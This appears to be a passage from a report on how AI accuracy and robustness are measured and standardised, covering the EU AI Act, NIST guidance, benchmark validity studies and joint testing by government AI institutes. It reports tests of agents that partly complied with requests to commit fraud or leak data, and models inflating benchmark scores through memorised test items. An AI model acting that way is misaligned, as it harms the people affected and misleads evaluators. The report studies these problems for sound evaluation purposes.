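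This is probably because the committee now has one part for each item in the Commission's request. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists the five items that the framework serves in this order: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Transparency would then be Part 2, accuracy Part 4 and robustness Part 5, which fits the abstract and the new projects.

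The new projects began less than 16 months before the December 2027 deadline. The committee can reuse earlier drafts, but European standards usually take much longer. The Commission aims to cut the average development time from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Late standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, but Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If they aren't, the Commission could adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", as a backup.

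Under Article 43, a provider of remote biometric identification may check its own compliance only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Without them, it needs an assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body. Providers of most other Annex III systems check their own compliance whether or not such standards exist.

Even when finished, the accuracy standard may not set minimum scores. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. A standard that covers exam marking, credit scoring and medical scans can hardly set one acceptable error rate for all of them. It could still help a great deal by specifying how providers must calculate a metric, report its uncertainty and justify a threshold.

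### Who writes the European standards

The committee decides whether the standards contain numbers, and the public has limited ways to see how it decides. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one of its working groups. The responsible department replied that it does not receive the minutes directly and holds no documents showing whom the experts work for. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. According to the Ombudsman's summary of the complaint, the group argued that the committee's membership and documents should be public and that large technology companies dominate its work.

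The group's legal argument starts from the 2016 James Elliott Construction ruling, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The group argues that the people who draft them should therefore be as open as other lawmakers. In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and the standards bodies must report every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society. But the Commission described standardisation as a private, consensus-based activity, and said it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements.

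If the committee let the provider set every threshold, the Commission could refuse to cite the standard because it doesn't fulfil the law, but it couldn't itself add a miss rate.

In April 2026, Anjinho (2026), the European Ombudsman, requested a meeting to explore whether the Commission has legal means to demand more transparency from the standards bodies. In her conclusion of 27 November, she asked the Commission to ensure greater transparency in how these bodies develop harmonised standards for AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests are not legally binding. The Commission's proposal to speed up standard-setting would add transparency duties for the standards bodies, but Parliament and the Council have yet to examine it.

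### Spain's guides and ETSI's continuous audits

While the harmonised standards are unfinished, national authorities can offer advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written guides for companies preparing for the Act, including Guide 9 on accuracy and Guide 10 on robustness. A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes both.

Guide 9 comes with a list of accuracy metrics and the types of model each one suits. Providers choose from this non-exhaustive list according to the system's purpose and the risks they have identified. The guide also recommends giving a measure of uncertainty with the system's outputs, keeping every metric in one central record, and not using the test data to choose a model's settings. The last recommendation prevents the inflated scores that come from reporting the best of several settings.

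Guide 10 makes the provider responsible for setting robustness objectives and metrics, designing experiments and deciding from the results whether the system meets the objectives. This closely resembles the workflow in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC series. More concretely, the guide recommends that providers measure robustness on hardware with the same memory, processor and speed as the deployed system. For a pedestrian detector, this would reveal a network that does well on a laboratory server but processes only 3 images per second in the car instead of 10.

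ETSI, another European standards body, covers AI systems that change after testing in its technical specification TS 104 008. Developers retrain models and the data they receive changes, so a test report can become outdated. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains how ETSI replaces the occasional audit with a repeating cycle. An organisation collects the requirements that apply to its system and translates them into metrics and thresholds that software can check. A schedule, a model update or a change in the data triggers a new round of measurements, and the software updates the system's compliance status. Outside auditors can inspect the evidence through a secure connection.

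ETSI thus specifies a process, and the organisation derives the thresholds. An organisation that adopts continuous audits also needs to choose a false-alarm rate for each check, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a problem, and the checks are independent, a stable model has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Keeping the yearly chance at 5% means lowering the rate to about 0.4% per check, which makes a small but real decline harder to detect.

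### NIST's framework and benchmark guidance

The United States has no federal law comparable to Article 15. Its best-known document on the subject is NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023. According to the framework, one challenge of managing risk is that experts have not agreed on robust and verifiable ways to measure the risk and trustworthiness of AI systems.

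Under the NIST framework, organisations should select metrics for their most significant risks, test the system in conditions similar to those in which they will use it, and document any risk they cannot measure. NIST states that the framework does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. An assessor can therefore use it to check whether a vehicle manufacturer considered night driving, but not whether a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 at night is acceptable.

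NIST's 2026 guidance is narrower and more technical. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers choosing a benchmark that fits the evaluation's purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. These practices address the kind of problem that arose with GPT-6 Astra, whose score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the test harness. Reporting the harness lets readers see why the two scores differ, although it doesn't reconcile them.

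NIST's companion paper on statistical models distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions, which helps evaluators calculate the right confidence interval. Both documents cover how to measure and report a score, but neither sets a score that a model must reach. They focus on language models, so they are of limited use for evaluating a camera system.

### The braking camera under Article 15

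Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only indirectly to a camera in an ordinary car. Article 2 exempts AI systems from most of the Act if they are in products covered by certain older laws, including those on approving new vehicle types. The Commission must instead take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle laws. Existing vehicle rules set pass marks for automatic braking, but these apply to the whole car in track tests. Automotive guidance such as ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the developer to set targets for the camera itself.

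If future vehicle rules repeated Article 15 word for word, the provider would first set the appropriate level of accuracy by working backwards from an accident rate to a miss rate. It would then choose metrics for the instructions and define the conditions that the camera must withstand. It would also decide how strong an attacker to consider, because Article 15 mentions inputs designed to make a model err, and plan how to check that performance stays consistent. The table lists the numbers the provider would have to choose, with values from the examples above where they exist and plausible values where they don't.

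| Duty in Article 15 | Number the provider must choose | Possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy | Tolerable rate of accidents from undetected pedestrians | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| | How often pedestrians step into the car's path | 0.1 per hour, or 1 in a city centre |
| | Share of the camera's misses that the second sensor also misses | 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10, or all |
| | Highest acceptable miss rate per encounter | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ at 0.1 encounters per hour |
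| | Highest acceptable rate of needless emergency stops | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Declared accuracy metrics | Score above which the camera reports a pedestrian | The score that meets the limit on needless stops |
| | How closely a predicted box must fit the pedestrian | An overlap of 0.5 or 0.7 |
| | Share of test encounters at night | 5% or 40% |
| | Confidence level and number of test encounters | 95%, with 3,000 encounters and no misses for a rate of 10⁻³ |
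| Robustness to errors and the environment | Largest change in each condition | 3° of tilt, a 20% loss of brightness |
| | Largest acceptable drop in recall, alone and in combination | 5 points |
| | Lowest acceptable recall in each condition | 90% in rain |
| Resistance to attacks | Norm and ε, or the size of a sticker on a pedestrian's clothes | 8/255 in the maximum norm |
| | Lowest acceptable accuracy under attack, and the computing time allowed for each attack | 70%, with 10 minutes per image |
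| Consistent performance | Time between repeat tests | 1 month |
| | Number of misses that triggers an investigation | 3 in 30,000 encounters |

Many of these numbers depend on one another, so a single early assumption can change the whole test programme. If the provider assumes that the two sensors fail independently, the camera may miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and 3,000 encounters without a miss are enough to show that it meets the target. If the provider assumes that the second sensor misses 1 in 10 of the pedestrians the camera misses, it needs 300,000 encounters without a miss. Article 15 doesn't specify which assumption to use, and a provider that makes the more cautious one has to do a hundred times as much testing.

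## Why evaluators have not agreed on common metrics

A provider that applied Article 15 to a braking camera would have to choose about 16 numbers, and a competitor could defend a different choice for nearly all of them. Shared metrics would remove many of these choices. But evaluators often disagree before they choose a metric, because they mean different things by the property they want to measure.

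### Competing definitions of robustness

Wang and colleagues surveyed robustness in image recognition, searching more than 3,000 documents and analysing over 400, including 30 earlier reviews and 15 standards. They found wide acceptance of the broad definition in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC series, the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. However, the standards differ on how robustness relates to similar properties, such as reliability. The 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 25059, which lists the qualities of an AI system, made robustness one part of reliability, alongside availability and fault tolerance. ISO/IEC TR 24028 and the draft of ISO/IEC 22989 instead make reliability a part of robustness.

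Suppose a pedestrian camera works well in rain but restarts itself once a day. Under ISO/IEC 25059, the restarts reduce its availability, which is separate from robustness, so the manufacturer could still report excellent robustness. Under the other two documents, the restarts would count against its robustness.

Earlier reviews had concentrated on adversarial robustness, and Wang and colleagues saw a need to clarify how it relates to corruption robustness. A crafted pixel pattern is easy to distinguish from a snowstorm, but other cases are harder to classify. The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 defines corruption robustness as handling differences between development data and deployment data. Wang and colleagues also describe it more narrowly, as robustness to unintended changes in data, such as blur or transmission errors. If developers trained a detector mostly on daytime images,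 night driving falls under the German definition but arguably not the narrower one, because a sharp photograph taken at night is undamaged. A benchmark of artificially degraded images would probably not test night driving.

Rotation can belong to either category, because the same range of angles could come from a loose camera mount or from an attacker. Evaluators would usually report the average result for a loose mount and the worst-case result for an attacker.

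The standards also mostly define robustness for a whole AI system, whereas researchers mostly test the model inside it. If a car's camera network fails in fog, the car may still brake reliably because it has a good second sensor. One evaluator could then correctly call the system robust while another correctly called the network fragile. Agreed definitions would settle such cases, but evaluators would still have to choose a norm and an ε, and either choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

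### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

Robustness has mathematical definitions, but many benchmarks for language models are meant to measure vaguer concepts, such as reasoning or harmlessness. A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the concept it is meant to measure.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well developers support such claims. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined the concept their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks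 used complete real-world tasks.

The team repeated the review for 46 of the papers and compared the answers. Agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages that depend on reviewers' judgement, such as the share of contested definitions, are approximate.

Bean and colleagues illustrate one threat to validity with AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on them therefore doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models, even if the benchmark's name suggests general mathematical ability.

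*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices, from design to maintenance. Quality varied greatly, and some commonly used benchmarks had significant problems. Most of the 24 did not report whether differences were statistically significant, and most did not make their results easy to replicate.

These reviews show how developers describe and document their tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked at the scores instead. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capabilities, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was said to measure. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in a similar order, and their rankings should be less similar to those from a reasoning benchmark.

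The safety benchmarks for the same concept often produced only weakly correlated rankings. The capability benchmarks often failed to distinguish one capability from another. A reasoning benchmark, for example, agreed about as well with benchmarks for other capabilities as with other reasoning benchmarks. In some cases, agreement depended more on a shared format, such as multiple choice, than on a shared concept.

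Two bias benchmarks may correlate weakly because their developers chose different but sensible definitions of bias, in which case a manager who wants "the bias score" has to decide which definition matters. But Desai and colleagues also found a benchmark that may measure the wrong thing. Models' accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, tracked their results on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their results on other bias benchmarks. A plausible reason is that many BBQ questions require careful reading, so a model with better reading comprehension scores higher regardless of its biases.

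When companies release a model, BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias they report. They have therefore nearly agreed on a common metric for bias, though it may be a poor one.

### Several institutes running the same tests

Even a valid benchmark needs a procedure that other teams can repeat. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean government AI institutes tested this by running the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results.

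On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore measured accuracy of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the software that extracts the final number. A correct answer counts as wrong if the software cuts it off too early or can't find the number. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

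With a pass mark of 95%, the model would originally have passed only in the US. After the correction, it would also have passed in Singapore, but not in the UK. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the remaining gap of 1.6 points between the UK and the US is about twice its standard error, assuming the two runs are independent. The gap could be due to chance or another small difference in procedure.

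The teams also ran SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text. This time each team deliberately wrote its own prompt. The UK gave basic instructions and measured an F1 score of 73.3%. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5%. The US spent more time on its prompt, asked for step-by-step reasoning and got 82.7%. No one had made a mistake, so the institutes suggested reporting the spread of scores across different prompts.

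*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports on a second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, which tested whether results change with the language of the test. The third and largest exercise covered agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts.

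In one part, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages to test whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. People and two other language models judged every result. One model judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The model judges were usually more lenient. If an agent started on a harmful request and paused to ask a question, the people recorded a failure because it had partly complied, while a model judge might record a pass.

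Such disagreements matter a lot when pass rates are low. Human annotators judged that the weaker agent behaved safely in about 23% of tasks. A judge that disagreed with them on 23% of tasks could report any pass rate from 0% to 46%. The annotators sometimes disagreed with each other too, and had to discuss, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

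In the other part, British, Australian and EU teams tested two models on 119 hacking exercises from two benchmarks. They changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the success rate.

| What the evaluators changed | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Answer extraction and length limits, GSM8K | 6.5 points between the highest and lowest score, 1.6 after correction |
| Prompts and examples, SQuAD2.0 | 9.4 points between the highest and lowest score |
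| A language model as judge instead of people | A different verdict on 15% to 41% of tasks |
| Randomness of answers, hacking exercises | Lower success for one of two models at high settings |
| Twice as much text allowed per attempt, hacking exercises | Almost none |
| Different agent instructions, or one tool removed, hacking exercises | No significant effect |

Some settings can therefore differ without much harm, although the results in the last three rows come from two fairly weak models. The choice of benchmark had a larger effect than any setting, since both models did far worse on one benchmark than on the other.

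Attempts to measure the effect of randomness also show how hard it is to hold conditions equal. Seah and colleagues used the same temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are, for both models. But one model had additional settings that excluded unlikely words at any temperature, which may be why it was less sensitive to temperature changes. The published accounts also disagree about which model got worse as the temperature rose. Seah and colleagues name Model E, while UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, names Model F.

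The summary also reports faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. The tasks were still solvable, but a team with a cleaner environment might have measured higher success rates for the same models.

### What the institutes agreed in July 2026

The institutes turned these lessons into *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under their group's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It covers tests graded by a program or a language model and is intended for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks.

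The members agree that evaluators should decide why they are testing and define the concept they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. They should check automated judges against human judgments, report uncertainty, and keep full records of every run. When comparing models, they should always use the same scoring rules and graders, but prompts and other settings may differ if the purpose is to find the best each model can do. By this standard, the three GSM8K scores should have matched, but the three SQuAD2.0 scores could legitimately differ.

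Evaluators should also tune their prompts on one part of the data and report results on another. The institutes suggest starting with 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. This split prevents inflated scores but makes the final score less precise. For a model with 95% accuracy, cutting the final set from 1,000 questions to 200 widens the 95% confidence interval from ±1.4 to ±3.0 percentage points. Two teams that split the questions differently will also report scores on different questions.

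The institutes left the choice of metric to evaluators, advising them to pick one that suits their purpose, such as average accuracy for typical use or a worst-case figure for risk. Their example is a program that screens job applicants. One employer may want high recall to avoid missing strong candidates, while another may want high precision to keep out unqualified ones.

The document does not cover interpreting results, testing agents, or deliberately attacking a model's safeguards. It also leaves open which checks a team with little money should do first, and whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists further disagreements among members from the discussions that preceded it, including how flexible a standard report template should be. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open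 questions in AI measurement* (2026) identifies agents as the next priority.

### Money, access and the EU's new contracts

Repeating other people's tests is expensive. In the fraud and leakage exercise, people had to assess about 2,800 records (two models, nine languages and 156 tasks) for just one run of each task. Companies have little reason to pay for work that mainly helps buyers compare them with their rivals, so much of it depends on governments. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the policy think tank IAPS, proposes joint funding to give the network a permanent secretariat and help members that lack resources.

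Access is the other constraint. The institutes ran their first exercise on a model with public weights, so anyone can download it and repeat the tests. Evaluators of closed models need the developer's cooperation and may have to accept conditions. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the third joint exercise, the institutes withheld all the models' names, so outsiders cannot check the results or compare them with the developers' claims.

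To make outside evaluation more dependable, the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, has proposed scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators would need expertise in the risk they assess and freedom from the developer's financial, managerial and operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop in July 2026 at which experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal and asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial independence. The criteria cover who may test a model but not which metrics to use, so two well-qualified evaluators could still choose different ones.

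The AI Office is also paying for common methods in one field, the cyber risks of advanced AI. It has chosen a consortium of the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and the French national metrology laboratory, LNE. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, the consortium aims to standardise tests of whether models can find software vulnerabilities and carry out attacks. It will build evaluation tools and assess models on request to help the AI Office enforce the AI Act. This could eventually produce shared measurements for cyber capabilities, but it won't help a manufacturer choose a miss rate for a pedestrian detector.

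### The case for common metrics

Wang and colleagues want standardised certification or widely accepted benchmarks, so that researchers can compare methods and models fairly. Suppliers who choose their own metrics can choose ones that make their products look good. For example, the supplier of a detector with many false alarms can report its accuracy. A common metric with a published minimum would also spare authorities from arguing over what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

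The joint exercises support part of this argument. Most of the gap on GSM8K disappeared once the teams compared their code, so some disagreement is avoidable. RobustBench is another success, because its fixed attacks exposed weaknesses in defences that had looked strong in their developers' own tests.

A common metric is useful only to the extent that it measures the property that matters. If a regulator required every company to report BBQ accuracy as its measure of bias, the scores would be comparable but might still mostly reflect reasoning ability rather than bias.

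### Standardising the process: confiance.ai

Other evaluators think that only procedures and reporting can be standardized, because the right metric depends on the application. The institutes' document largely takes this approach. The Canadian government makes a related case in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which asks evaluators to publish enough for others to understand, trust and use their results.

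French industry has a worked-out version of this idea in confiance.ai, a publicly funded research programme on trustworthy AI. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe its process for testing a model with altered inputs. Before the test, the organisation must state the largest deviation in the model's behaviour that it can tolerate, and the strength of the alteration at which that limit applies. An engineer then follows these steps:

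1. Record the task, the type of data and the type of alteration, such as a change in brightness.
2. Choose a suitable tool from the programme's collection, which includes tools for blur, sensor noise, dead pixels and adversarial attacks.
3. Alter the test data, run the model and measure its performance.
4. Compare the result with the model's performance on the original data.
5. If the difference is within the limit, report that the model meets the requirement. If it is slightly too large, weaken the alteration until the model stays within the limit. If it is far too large, stop and report that.

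Suppose a manufacturer allows a pedestrian detector's recall to fall by at most 5 percentage points when images lose 20% of their brightness. Recall falls from 95% on the original images to 88% on the darkened ones, a drop of 7 points. An engineer then tries a 15% loss and measures 91%, a drop of 4 points, so she can report that the detector stays within the limit at a 15% loss of brightness. This is more useful than reporting only the failure, because the manufacturer could add a brighter headlamp or restrict driving at dusk. But she must also state clearly that the detector fails the original requirement.

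The process is easy to follow and works for any metric. It also leaves room for judgement, since Awadid and Robert do not define how large a "slight" excess is. At a drop of 12 points, one engineer might stop and another continue. Because each organisation sets its own limit, two suppliers can follow every step and still report results that a buyer can't compare.

The programme's partners have tried the framework on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual quality control. Awadid and Robert report that feedback from industry helped improve the tools, but the results are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether two teams following the process would reach the same conclusion about the same model.

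### When a metric becomes a target

Some evaluators doubt that any fixed metric can stay useful, because developers will optimise for it until it no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones. Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because leading models appeared to have seen some of the problems in training. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 300 of 1,000 public test questions and can solve 80% of the rest. It scores 86%, ahead of a better model that has seen none of the questions and scores 83%.

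The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns about memorised questions and saturated benchmarks, on which the best models all score too high to tell apart. It adds that automatic grading encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score, even if that is a poor substitute for what they want to know. This is consistent with the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, of which 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score and 40.7% used only exact matching.

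Still, the effect of optimisation is easy to exaggerate. Image classifiers kept nearly the same ranking on the new ImageNet test set, despite years of tuning to the old one. The objection also applies much more strongly to a fixed test set than to a metric. If a developer raises a detector's recall on new pedestrians every year without adding false alarms, the detector has improved, whereas a gain on the same 100 pedestrians may not carry over to others.

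Regulators could therefore keep a metric and replace the test data. The institutes recommend keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk that models are trained on them. This conflicts with the demand for open reporting, because outsiders can't check questions they can't see. An independent laboratory could hold the data and let a few qualified evaluators inspect it, but someone would have to pay the laboratory to collect and label new data for every round of tests.
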